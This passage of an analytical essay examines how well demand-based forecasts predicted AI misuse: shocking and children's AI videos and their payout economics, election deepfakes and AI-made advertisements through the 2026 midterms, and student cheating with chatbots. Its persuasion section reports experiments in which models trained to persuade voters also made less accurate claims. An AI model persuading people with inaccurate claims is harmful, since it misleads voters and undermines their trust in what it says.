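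The evidence is strongest for appetite, because people sought out violent material when nobody recommended it. Most of LiveLeak's visitors in 2014 had to go to the site themselves, and Oosterwijk's students could have picked the neutral picture instead. But the size of that appetite depends heavily on the kind of violence and on how easy it is to see. Many people, for example, came across the ISIS videos on the news. The idea hardly applies to toddlers, who presumably weren't searching for injured cartoon characters and whose parents had typed "Peppa Pig".

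Researchers can separate a platform's recommendations from the viewer's own taste by using accounts with no viewing history. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, did this with 10,742 TikTok videos and classed 59% as "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI content mass-produced to attract views. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that this was three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, also describes the study as a test of fresh accounts. People's tastes probably do not differ threefold between two such popular apps, so the platforms' choices must matter a good deal.

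The test has two weaknesses as evidence about shock content. Slop is a much wider category than shock, and Kapwing's figures don't show how much of it was violent or disgusting. Recommendations also depend on other users' behavior, so a new account's feed partly reflects what strangers have already watched. Papadamou and colleagues made their simulated child click at random to remove its preferences, but other users' preferences could still affect what it was shown.

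If a video costs c to make and the platform pays r per view, the producer breaks even at c/r views. To use invented figures, if a platform pays $0.50 per thousand views, a $200 animation needs 400,000 views to break even and a $1 AI clip needs 2,000. The videos of women being shot averaged about 6,500 views each, so at that rate each would have earned about $3, which is more than the cost of the AI clip but far less than the cost of the animation. Cheap production therefore makes it profitable to serve audiences that used to be too small, and a forecaster should expect a wider range of shocking themes as well as more videos on the old ones.

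Because AI videos are cheap to make, creators can also profit by guessing what will trend. In a conversation published by Brookings (2026), a researcher recalls YouTubers who taught others to make AI children's videos at scale, on the theory that something would eventually trend. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes one such teacher, with over a million followers, who used ChatGPT to write nonsense lyrics and a video generator to animate them within minutes. Lajka interviewed a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan for whom AI children's videos had become a full-time job. Similarly, the channels in the war network switched together from videos about Armenia and Azerbaijan to videos about Ukraine, and some later switched to Iran. The researchers consider this consistent with testing which conflict gets the most engagement.

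To qualify for payouts, however, creators need an existing audience. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) reports that TikTok's programme required at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days as of August 2026. Beginners must therefore build or buy an audience before earning anything. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found YouTube channels with a combined 193 million subscribers that had changed identity completely after appearing on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts. Channels that used AI were more likely to have done so. Some sellers may inflate their subscriber numbers, so the real audience is probably smaller.

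If payouts were the main cause, stopping them should reduce the supply. YouTube tightened its rules on mass-produced videos on 15 July 2025, but the war network kept publishing throughout the following months, and 23 of its 26 channels were still active in March 2026. The researchers saw advertisements on the videos but could not tell whether the channels received any of the money. The network's continued publishing is only weak evidence against the payout explanation, because YouTube seems to have enforced its rules inconsistently. It suspended payments to five children's channels only after the New York Times had named them. Many channels also earn money in ways that YouTube's payout rules do not cover.

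A rule on X offers a cleaner test. On 3 March 2026 the company announced that anyone who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without labelling them would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence (Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026)). X would still let people share the videos (404 Media, 2026), so the rule changed the payment without removing the audience. Counting unlabelled war videos from paid and unpaid accounts before and after that date would show how much of the supply depended on money. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

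Payouts probably explain the volume of this material better than its content, since the tutorials recommended nursery rhymes rather than beatings. Someone paid by the view will make violent videos only if people watch them and the platform shows them, so money amplifies those two causes.

### Did total viewing rise?

No study has measured whether people now watch more shock content than they did before AI, or whether AI videos have replaced older ones. More uploads don't necessarily mean more viewing, because people's time is limited.

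Existing figures cannot fill the gap. View counts leave out the videos that people stopped watching. Kapwing's percentages measure the share of a new user's feed, which can rise while the time people spend on violent or disgusting videos stays the same. The percentages are also hard to compare over time. LA School Report cites Kapwing's November 2025 finding that about 21% of YouTube's feed was low-quality AI video. A third of TikTok's 59% in June 2026 is about 20%, almost the same figure, but Kapwing may have reused its earlier result.

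There are hints that AI children's videos replace other videos. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay told Fortune (2026) that AI videos were "really just an escalation" of problems YouTube already had with children. The teacher in Pakistan similarly defended herself by arguing that children's television had always relied on visual effects. A toddler given a tablet for half an hour will watch something for that time, so AI clips mostly displace other videos. Parents care a great deal whether the displaced videos are good programmes or older, poor ones, but nobody has measured that either.

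AI could more plausibly increase viewing of violent scenes that once required a crime or a special-effects budget to film. Realistic clips of adults beating babies were rare on mainstream platforms because they were difficult, dangerous or illegal to produce. Viewers could not have been watching many such clips before, though they may have been watching something nearly as unpleasant.

Researchers could settle part of the question for children by repeating Papadamou and colleagues' simulation of a toddler browsing YouTube, starting from the same search terms, and comparing the result with the original 3.5%. The team released its classifier and 4,797 hand-labelled videos, but the classifier would need retraining because AI videos look different from the cartoons of 2018. YouTube has also changed its recommendations since then, but this would still be the only comparison with a baseline from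 before generative AI.

### How precise the forecast could have been

In mid-2022 a forecaster could have predicted with some confidence that people would use cheap video tools to make disturbing cartoons for small children and fake footage of attacks. Elsagate was a precedent for the cartoons, and many people had already watched ISIS videos for information, which suggested there would be demand for footage of attacks. Oosterwijk's experiments also suggested that scenes of people attacking other people would do better than close-ups of injuries. The videos of women being shot, migrants being threatened and children being beaten fit this prediction but only weakly confirm it, because journalists also choose such videos for being outrageous.

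The same evidence was less helpful for predicting where the videos would appear. It pointed correctly to YouTube for children's videos. For violence, the history of LiveLeak and BestGore suggested specialised sites, but reporters found the AI versions on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. A forecaster would have done better to ask which platforms paid for views than where gore had appeared before. No one could have predicted the warring vegetables, and the decline in Upworthy's clicks suggests that a list of formats would have gone out of date quickly anyway.

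Timing depended on the technology. The public image generators of 2022 made still pictures, and the arrival of cheap video could not be predicted from past demand. A forecast based on AI capabilities was better suited to predicting the timing, but it could have overestimated how good the tools needed to be. Videos did not have to be realistic to attract toddlers, who gave millions of views to videos in which an animated horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg.

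## Political deception in elections

Forecasters expected political deception more than any other misuse of generative AI. Many reasoned from what the models could do and predicted a large increase in convincing lies. Others predicted little change because they reasoned from what voters wanted to read, and some published that prediction before the 2024 elections. We can therefore compare the two methods using real forecasts.

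### Forecasts of a flood

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses its researchers could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. They reasoned that such models, together with earlier advances in synthetic images, audio and video, made it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns.

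In May 2019 OpenAI released a second, larger version of GPT-2 and named some of the factors behind the decision. These included the strength of demand for beneficial uses, but not how many propagandists needed more text than they could produce.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no working code or actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but this is evidence only of capability. Those nine months were also a weak test of demand, because the best version was unavailable for nearly all of them, GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

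The best-known warning about the 2024 elections came from the World Economic Forum. In September 2023 it surveyed more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. The Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) connects this ranking to the elections due in several major economies, and its *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) describes AI as amplifying distorted information that could destabilise societies.

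Nobody can score this forecast properly, because the respondents ranked dangers against one another instead of predicting how many fakes would circulate, how many voters would see them or how many would change their minds. They also judged misinformation of every kind, so a year with few deepfakes would not prove them wrong.

### The argument from demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier make the opposing case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argue that producing more misinformation increases its spread only if people want misinformation they can't find or if the supply is limited. They think neither is true, because false stories are already abundant, free and mostly unread, and people have always been able to invent more.

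The evidence on who consumes misinformation predates generative AI. The average internet user sees very little of it, and a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most of it. These users have no special access to false stories, so they must consume more because they are more interested. Conspiracy theories are about equally available everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries.

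Demand for political lies is much easier to satisfy than demand for fake nudes. Simon, Altay and Mercier observe that the details of a false story matter less than the broad narrative it supports. Many different stories about ballots will satisfy someone who believes that officials rigged an election. But someone who wants a fake nude of a particular colleague can't make do with one of an actress, and before 2019 the picture they wanted usually did not exist. A forecaster can look for this difference in advance by asking whether existing products are good substitutes for the one that AI would supply.

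They argue that better fakes should not matter much either. Photoshop could already make fake pictures look real, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would never see the improved fakes. Misleading content is also rare next to reliable content, which AI can improve too. They calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance. AI can also write personalised messages, but it does not cover the cost of reaching readers, which is the limiting step.

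They also worried that alarm about elections would overshadow other problems, including nonconsensual pornography, identity theft and scams. Two of these three are major cases in the preceding sections, so they were right about where misuse would occur as well as about elections.

In a column of 8 October 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) applied the same reasoning to the 2024 American campaign. He predicted that AI-generated misinformation would not be a major problem, because so many other kinds were already widespread. His main example was the belief that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Aggrieved supporters wanted to believe it and Trump told them it was true, so nobody needed a fake video of officials forging ballots.

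### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan checked these predictions in their study for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the same study the introduction cites for its cost estimates. They reviewed all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024 and judged whether each was meant to deceive.

Of the 78 cases in the collection, 39 showed no deceptive intent. The most common use among these was campaigning, with 22 cases, 19 of which seemed intended to improve campaign material. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were attempts at political deception.

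Making the deceptive items without AI would have cost an estimated few hundred dollars at most, including hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor. The most famous was a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call played a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily. One video in the collection turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

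Fakes made without AI were also far more common. Fact-checkers call them "cheap fakes", and they include slowed-down speeches, old footage with a new caption and clips with a word cut out. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made items. The ratio was about 10 to 1 among items an Indian fact-checker reviewed, and over 20 to 1 in Bangladesh. If the American ratio is right, banning AI fakes altogether would have removed about one fake in eight.

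These ratios count items that fact-checkers chose to examine. They don't show how many people saw each kind, and a single deepfake could have a larger audience than seven cheap fakes.

The database has gaps too. Kapoor and Narayanan found the total surprisingly low and accepted that many entries might be missing, though the German Marshall Fund's list, which starts in September 2023, has only 133. Both lists depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved. That is much easier with a cloned voice than with a written post, so a database is most likely to miss written text, the kind of content that GPT-2's makers worried about.

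The cost estimates are also per item. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a party that wants one fake, but a thousand different fakes would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars without AI. The estimates show that AI was unnecessary for the deceptions people attempted in 2024, but they do not show whether cheap production could support a campaign that nobody had tried.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted in 2023 that AI would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation, so they were not neutral judges. But the count of 78 came from WIRED, and other observers of the American election reached a similar view. The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation in 2024, and that bad actors relied mainly on staged or misrepresented images. Cowen's forecast was correct, as was Simon, Altay and Mercier's for 2024.

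### The 2026 midterms

Warnings about AI disinformation returned before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and renews the warning. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that campaigns and their allies spent that amount, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle.

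The multiple is so large because the 2024 figure was only $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) shows that total spending on political advertisements had passed $7 billion by late October, so the AI advertisements that researchers identified accounted for less than 3% of the total.

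The $187 million is also mostly the cost of showing the advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 164 AI advertisements by early September, with just under $80 million behind them, or almost $490,000 each. If filming one conventionally would have cost $20,000, an invented figure, free production would cut the total cost by about 4%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of advertisements would then rise by about 2%. As with the invented fraud in the introduction, AI can take over much of the production without adding much to the number of advertisements. The spending figures are what we would expect if AI were replacing conventional production.

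AI advertisements can deceive even when they only replace conventional ones. PolitiFact examined one in which James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, appears to read out his old posts on X. He wrote the posts, but AI generated the footage. Many older attack advertisements would have had an actor read the posts over a photograph, and viewers would have known that they were not watching Talarico. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 69% of the AI advertisements carried no disclaimer and that these accounted for 78% of the spending, so the better-funded ones were less likely to disclose. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, gives a share above 70% for October. No federal rule requires disclosure, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated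 political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws.

Neither side of the earlier debate had predicted this. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote about demand from audiences, but campaigns also create demand, and for decades they had wanted vivid pictures of their opponents looking bad for their attack advertisements. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study which found that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they expected journalists and the public to react badly. If so, fear of embarrassment was the main limit on campaigns' use of it in 2024, and many had lost that fear by 2026.

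The difference between the parties supports this reading. Both had access to the same tools at the same prices, yet 90% of the AI advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to Deck. A forecast based only on cost or capability would predict similar rates of adoption. The gap could be partly an artefact, because the Wesleyan researchers find many of the advertisements through news reports and disclaimers, and miss uses of AI that are neither reported nor disclosed. But only a large amount of undetected Democratic use would close it.

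A forecaster in mid-2022 could have foreseen that campaigns would want to use AI. It was much harder to foresee when they would stop being embarrassed to use it, and the evidence from 2024 was misleading on that point. It is unknown whether voters saw more deception in 2026, because the available totals count only advertisements made with AI.

Private individuals had little difficulty making fakes either. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated tests that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, had run on six image generators in the spring. They asked for images supporting false election claims and found that only one company's product had become clearly safer. Since people could easily make fakes in both years, safeguards probably don't explain why AI-made lies played such a small role in 2024.

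### Influence campaigns run with AI

Governments were also using deceptive content to try to sway foreign voters long before language models existed. Russia ran a large Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election. A study that Brookings described before the 2024 vote found no link between exposure to that campaign and changes among the people who saw it. Perhaps 90% of American voters know which party they will support before they know the candidate, which leaves few people to persuade.

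In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped a more inventive Iranian operation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to create seven fake reporters and write articles in their names. They then placed almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world.

This matters for the argument from demand because the operatives had found a way around the limiting step, which is reaching an audience. Posting on social media is free but reaches hardly anyone, whereas a real outlet has readers who already trust it. AI helped by making the invented reporters consistent and fluent enough to convince an editor. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that journalism's revenue fell drastically over two decades, and an outlet short of staff may be glad of free articles. That would be an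 unmet demand that nobody measured, because it came from editors.

Still, 100 stories is a small number, and the case is known because OpenAI caught it. There is no public figure for how many people read or believed the stories. The operation shows that AI can help with distribution, contrary to what *Misinformation reloaded?* assumed, and a forecaster should watch for the same method on a larger scale.

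### Chatbots that persuade

All of these arguments assume that people's demand for certain stories is fixed and that suppliers compete to meet it. A machine that changes what people want to believe would undermine this approach. Simon, Altay and Mercier set this possibility aside in 2023, in a note where they called the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation "entirely speculative".

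Simon and Altay defended their position after the 2024 elections in *Generative AI and elections*, citing experiments on written messages. In one, GPT-4's messages persuaded people, but those tailored to the individual reader were not statistically significantly more persuasive than general ones. They also cited a review that judged the effects of language models small so far and was inconclusive about whether better models would increase them.

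Those experiments used single messages, but later ones tested conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person increased persuasiveness much less, which agrees with the earlier finding. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

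*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voting preferences. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. These effects are larger than those usually measured for television advertisements. Scam researchers have since found evidence that chatbots can also win trust. In their week-long trial, people trusted a language model more than a human operator.

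So persuasion can change demand, at least among people who talk to a chatbot. But the experimenters recruited participants and asked them to have the conversation, which removed the step that Simon and Altay consider the main obstacle. Outside a study, people would be persuaded this way only if they chose to discuss politics with a chatbot and the chatbot was biased.

Only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). A separate analysis of chatbot records found that users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for a judgement about whom to support.

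A rough calculation shows how much this limits the effect. Suppose that 8% of voters consult a chatbot, that every one of these chatbots favours the same candidate, and that 3% of their users switch sides as a result. The last figure is invented. Then

0.08 × 0.03 = 0.0024

or 0.24% of voters switch. Each of them takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by about half a percentage point. That would decide only very close races. But the figure grows in proportion to use, and if half of all voters consulted such a chatbot the margin would move by three points.

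The chatbots that people used showed little sign of a bias towards falsehood. The Brennan Center tested six of them between February and August 2026, and they consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about rigged machines and mass voter fraud. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that answers on when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, though they were accurate less often in Spanish. Cowen had suggested in 2023 that language models might give people a chance to ask for relatively objective answers, and on conspiracy theories the chatbots largely did. They were much worse at recognising fakes, and most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had generated themselves.

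A forecaster who wants early warning of mass persuasion should track how many people ask chatbots for political advice and who controls the answers. The number of fake images in circulation is a poor indicator of mass persuasion.

### Other countries

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that generative AI could do more harm elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan think the argument fits best where a race is close and polarised and both parties can reach voters equally well, because partisans there already have all the misinformation they want. In a country with few news outlets and one dominant party, a false story might have no competition. Simon and Altay make a similar concession about places or topics with little information in circulation.

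The evidence from 2024 does not support the worst fears about AI deception in elections. Cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes in the United States, and by a larger ratio in India and Bangladesh. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Indians used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information. The ratios come from fact-checkers with different resources, though, and those without good detection tools will miss some deepfakes or classify them as ordinary edits.

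In Indonesia, supporters of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of many human rights abuses, used AI to portray him as a likable cartoon, and he became president. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as familiar propaganda that would have cost very little without AI, and they are probably right about the cost. But because the cartoon contained no false statement, a count of deceptive fakes would leave it out, even if it influenced more voters than anything in the count. A forecast about "misinformation" can therefore be accurate and still miss the uses of AI that most affect an election.

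### Effects that nobody can see

A flood of AI-generated deception could have gone unnoticed, because machine-written posts look like human ones and influence operations hide. Its effect on the result is hard to measure, because an election happens only once and cannot be compared with the same election without AI. AI can also have effects other than changing votes. Politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a tactic researchers call the liar's dividend, and people who constantly hear about deepfakes may trust accurate news less. Simon, Altay and Mercier think alarmist warnings could cause some of that distrust.

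The reply has some force against claims that AI had no effect, because small effects would be invisible in a national result. It has much less force against the conclusion that no flood occurred. A large increase in fakes that people read and believed should have appeared in fact-checkers' counts, which include AI fakes even when nobody recognises them as AI, and cheap fakes dominated those counts in 2024. The same counts for 2026, broken down by type of fake and with estimated views, would be the best available test of whether the argument from demand still holds now that campaigns use AI openly.

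## Essays written for students to hand in

Researchers had surveyed cheating at schools and universities for decades before generative AI arrived, and ghostwritten essays had a price. Nobody had made a full count of sexual fakes or shock videos before then. Cheating therefore offers the best chance of separating substitution, in which AI replaces older ways of cheating, from expansion, in which it adds to the total.

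### What students bought before ChatGPT

Researchers call it contract cheating when a student gets someone else to do an assignment, usually for money. The student orders an essay of a given standard from a website or posts the task for writers to bid on. *Contract cheating & the market in essays* (Rigby, Burton and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that the British market was worth £200 million in 2006. One contractor's 21 jobs cost an average of £71 each, excluding dissertations, and 13 other writers charged between £43 and £300. A group of 96 cheaper providers charged about $32 per 1,000 words around 2018.

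In surveys of 54,514 university students between 1978 and 2016, 3.5% said they had paid someone for an assignment. In the samples from 2014 onwards the share was 15.7%, but more of those samples came from outside North America, so the two figures may cover different populations. Both are probably too low, because most of the surveys relied on volunteers and over half did not clearly promise anonymity.

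Cheating in general was far more common. The Josephson Institute surveyed American high school students from 1992 to 2010 and each time found that a majority had cheated on a test in the past year, according to Education Week (2011). Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024) gives a figure of about 64% for 2002 to 2015. Most cheating was free, since students could copy from a friend or a website.

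### Price and the fear of being caught

Rigby and colleagues tested how many students would buy an essay under different terms. They recruited 90 undergraduates at three British universities, each with a real assignment due in two or three weeks. Each student chose eight times between writing the essay and buying one of three on offer. The essays differed in grade, price (£25 to £100), risk of being caught (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100) and penalty (a zero for the course unit or repeating the year).

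Half the students chose to buy at least once, and seven bought every time. The choices were hypothetical, and students might have exaggerated their willingness or hidden it from the academics in the room. Still, 50% is far enough above the share who admitted paying to suggest a large unmet demand. The experiment also removed an obstacle by guaranteeing the grade, whereas real buyers often got poor or plagiarised work, or nothing at all, and PayPal would not refund them.

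The results allow a comparison between price and fear. For the group of students who were open to buying, the researchers estimated how much each feature added to an essay's appeal. The mildest combination of risk and penalty added 1.284, the harshest subtracted 2.053, and each extra pound in price subtracted 0.014. Moving from the mildest rules to the harshest therefore put students off as much as a price increase of

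(1.284 + 2.053) / 0.014 ≈ £238

That is more than three times the average price of £71. Raising only the penalty was equivalent to about £84, and raising only the risk to about £63. These numbers are rough because the sample was small, but under the harshest rules the researchers found no essay that students would reliably pay anything for. Even a free essay would not have tempted many of them unless it was also hard to detect.

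ChatGPT made essays almost free, and students no longer had to deal with a dishonest seller. Its text was also new, so software that looks for copied passages could not match it to a source. A forecaster in mid-2022 who had read about this experiment could have predicted that students would hand in AI essays, but their estimate of the share who would do it could have been anywhere from a few percent to half.

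### The same schools before and after

The first evidence after ChatGPT's release suggested that students were cheating about as much as before. Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford, surveys American high school students anonymously about specific acts, such as copying word for word, without using the word "cheating". *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023) reports that for years 60% to 70% of students had admitted to at least one such act in the past month, and that the figure stayed about the same or fell slightly in 2023.

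In the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan, Victor Lee, Denise Pope and Sarah Miles cite their comparison of the same schools before and after ChatGPT's release, which also found no change. They give figures for one act, paraphrasing or copying a few sentences without attribution. In 2019, between 21% and 30.1% of students reported it, depending on whether their school was private, public or charter. In 2023, the range was 24.8% to 31.2%. The researchers consider the difference noise.

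*Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) extends the finding with a survey of 4,354 students at six American high schools, which found that AI had not changed the patterns of cheating. The paper appeared in February 2026, but the survey took place in the middle of 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

These findings are weaker evidence against an increase in cheating than they look. A student who copied one piece of homework a month in 2019 and now has a chatbot do all of it counts once in both surveys. About two thirds of students already admit to some form of cheating, so the share answering yes has little room to rise. Students who paste in a chatbot's answer may also not think of it as copying from "another source".

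Students may hide AI cheating more than older kinds. Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates, which asks students how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones. Some students get an extra statement about the sensitive behavior, and the difference between the group averages gives an estimate of the share who have done it. The estimate for AI cheating was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly. Surveys that ask directly would therefore understate the growth in cheating if students are more secretive about AI than they were about copying, but the trend would be unaffected if they were always this secretive.

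In Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone’s Doing It*, two brothers at an American high school said that cheating had spread from a handful of students in each class to most of them, most of the time, and to more kinds of assignment. This is the account of only two students, and some of what they described didn't involve chatbots, such as sending photos of homework over Snapchat.

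### Help with an essay and handing in AI text

Later surveys show a large rise in the use of AI for schoolwork, but much of this is not cheating. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates, the third in an annual series by the Higher Education Policy Institute. The poll asked students how they had ever used AI to prepare assessed work.

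| Use of AI in assessed work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| Having concepts explained | 36% | 58% | 61% |
| Generating text, then editing it | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Including AI text directly | 3% | 8% | 12% |

A headline that 94% of students use AI for assessed work is therefore true, but readers can learn almost nothing about cheating from it. The last row comes closest to the old practice of handing in someone else's essay, but some of those students may have had permission, since universities increasingly set work that requires AI. The question also does not distinguish pasting a paragraph from pasting a whole essay.

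The share of students who included AI text directly probably rose, from 8% in the previous year's poll to 12% in the new one. Freeman (2025) gave the earlier figure as 18%, but the 2026 report lists 18% for students who generated text and then edited it with a digital tool. Comparing that 18% with the new 12% would misleadingly suggest that the practice had become rarer.

A different company ran the 2024 poll, so the rise from 8% to 12% is the safer comparison. That rise is small, and each poll has a margin of error of about three points. But by then the shares of students who had AI explain concepts or who edited AI text had nearly stopped growing, while the share using AI in the way closest to cheating was still rising.

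The share of students who considered it acceptable to include AI text directly also rose, from 3% in 2024 to 15% in 2026. The share who said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI fell from 53% to 42% in a year. Rigby and colleagues' results suggest that this decline matters more than any further fall in price.

American surveys find a similar minority. In Challenge Success's data for the school years 2023–24 and 2024–25, about one student in ten reported having AI write a whole paper, while 49% used it for ideas in 2024–25. Small (2026) reports in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* that the Pew Research Center found 54% of teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork, up from 13% who used ChatGPT for it in 2023. One in ten used them for most or all of it. The 60% in the headline is the share who thought students at their school often cheated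 with AI. They were estimating what others do, and some of them probably counted help their teachers allow.

Surveys found stable cheating rates for as long as researchers kept asking the same questions, up to about 2024. British data since then show a slow rise in the most serious use. A single figure without a baseline can't show whether cheating has increased. Sarat (2026), in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*, is right that the problem existed long before ChatGPT, but 47% could be higher or lower than the share at Harvard ten years earlier.

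### The fall of Chegg

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help by subscription, has had the clearest losses. It reported revenue of $78 million for the third quarter of 2025, down 42% from a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) gives $46.5 million for the same quarter of 2026, down another 40%, for a total fall of about 65% in two years. Revenue from academic services halved in the second year, from $60.2 million to $30 million, while the company's job-skills business shrank by only 6%.

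Chegg blames its decline on fewer visitors and subscribers, and says that free and paid AI services added to the pressure. This is strong evidence that students replaced Chegg with AI, since they were leaving a paid service while their use of AI for coursework grew. It is weaker evidence of cheating, because some subscribers wanted answers to hand in and others wanted an explanation, and a chatbot provides both.

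Chegg's revenue is also a poor measure of how much help students get in total. It would fall by the same amount whether former subscribers now ask chatbots the same number of questions or ten times as many. Essay companies might have offered a better test, but they are mostly private and publish no comparable accounts.

### Substitution and expansion, worked through

Suppose that B is the share of students who handed in work written by someone else before AI, A is the share who now hand in AI text, and P is the share who still use only the old methods. The change in the share who cheat this way is

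A + P − B

The British poll suggests that A is 12%. P is unknown. Setting it to zero favours substitution as much as possible, and the answer then depends on B. If B is 3.5%, the long-run share who admitted paying, the total has risen by 8.5 percentage points and more than tripled. If B is 15.7%, the share since 2014, the total has fallen by 3.7 points. Lee, Pope and Miles think the share who now have AI write a whole paper, one in ten, is similar to the share who used to hand in copied papers, some of which they may have bought online or from a classmate. If B is therefore 10%, the total has risen by two points.

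These surveys covered different students and asked different questions, so none of the three results is a reliable estimate. Even for this kind of misuse, which has the best records, the uncertainty about the past is larger than the change forecasters are trying to measure.

Disciplinary records are weak evidence of whether students are replacing plagiarism with AI. *ChatGPT Cheating Is Rising. Here’s How AI-Schools Respond*, a blog post by the company Crossover, cites a survey in which confirmed cases of AI cheating rose from 1.6 to 5.1 per 1,000 students in a year while plagiarism fell. These figures suggest substitution, but the confirmed rate is only about half a percent, far below what students admit to in polls, and plagiarism cases could have fallen because students switched to something harder to prove.

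Counting students also misses how often each one cheats. If 100 students each bought one essay a year and 120 now each have AI write five, the number of cheating students has risen by 20% but the number of essays has risen sixfold. At £71 an essay, few students could have bought all their coursework, so AI probably had its largest effect on the number of essays per cheating student. The surveys do not count essays. The closest measure is Pew's figure of one in ten using chatbots for most or all of their schoolwork, though that includes permitted use.

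### How good the forecast would have been

Existing demand correctly predicted that students would use AI to write essays. Students were already paying for essays and copying for free, and many more would have bought an essay if it had been safe. A forecast based on AI capabilities would also have predicted AI essays, but could easily have overstated how many students would hand them in. In the British poll, 42% of students agreed that AI content would get a good grade in their subject, but only 12% had ever included it unedited.

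The scale of AI cheating was much harder to predict, because it depended on what had kept other students from buying essays. Price, effort and untrustworthy sellers stopped mattering almost at once. Fear of being caught has declined more slowly, and some students would not cheat on any terms. Half of Rigby and colleagues' sample never bought an essay, but the experiment could not distinguish those who objected on principle from those who wanted a better offer. A forecaster who looked only at essay companies would also have missed the largest change, the demand for explanations, summaries and ideas, for which Chegg's subscribers were better evidence.

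Demand may also depend on what other students do. In *An immediate danger from AI*, a professor argues that chatbots reveal how many students would rather have a credential than an education, but he allows that some may value learning and cheat because their peers seem to. Rigby and colleagues had expected the same pressure to enlarge the essay market. If they are right, Pew's finding that most teenagers think AI cheating is common at their school is a reason to expect more of it. Surveys from before 2022 could not have measured that belief.

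## Hacking, mass-casualty weapons and attacks on AI systems

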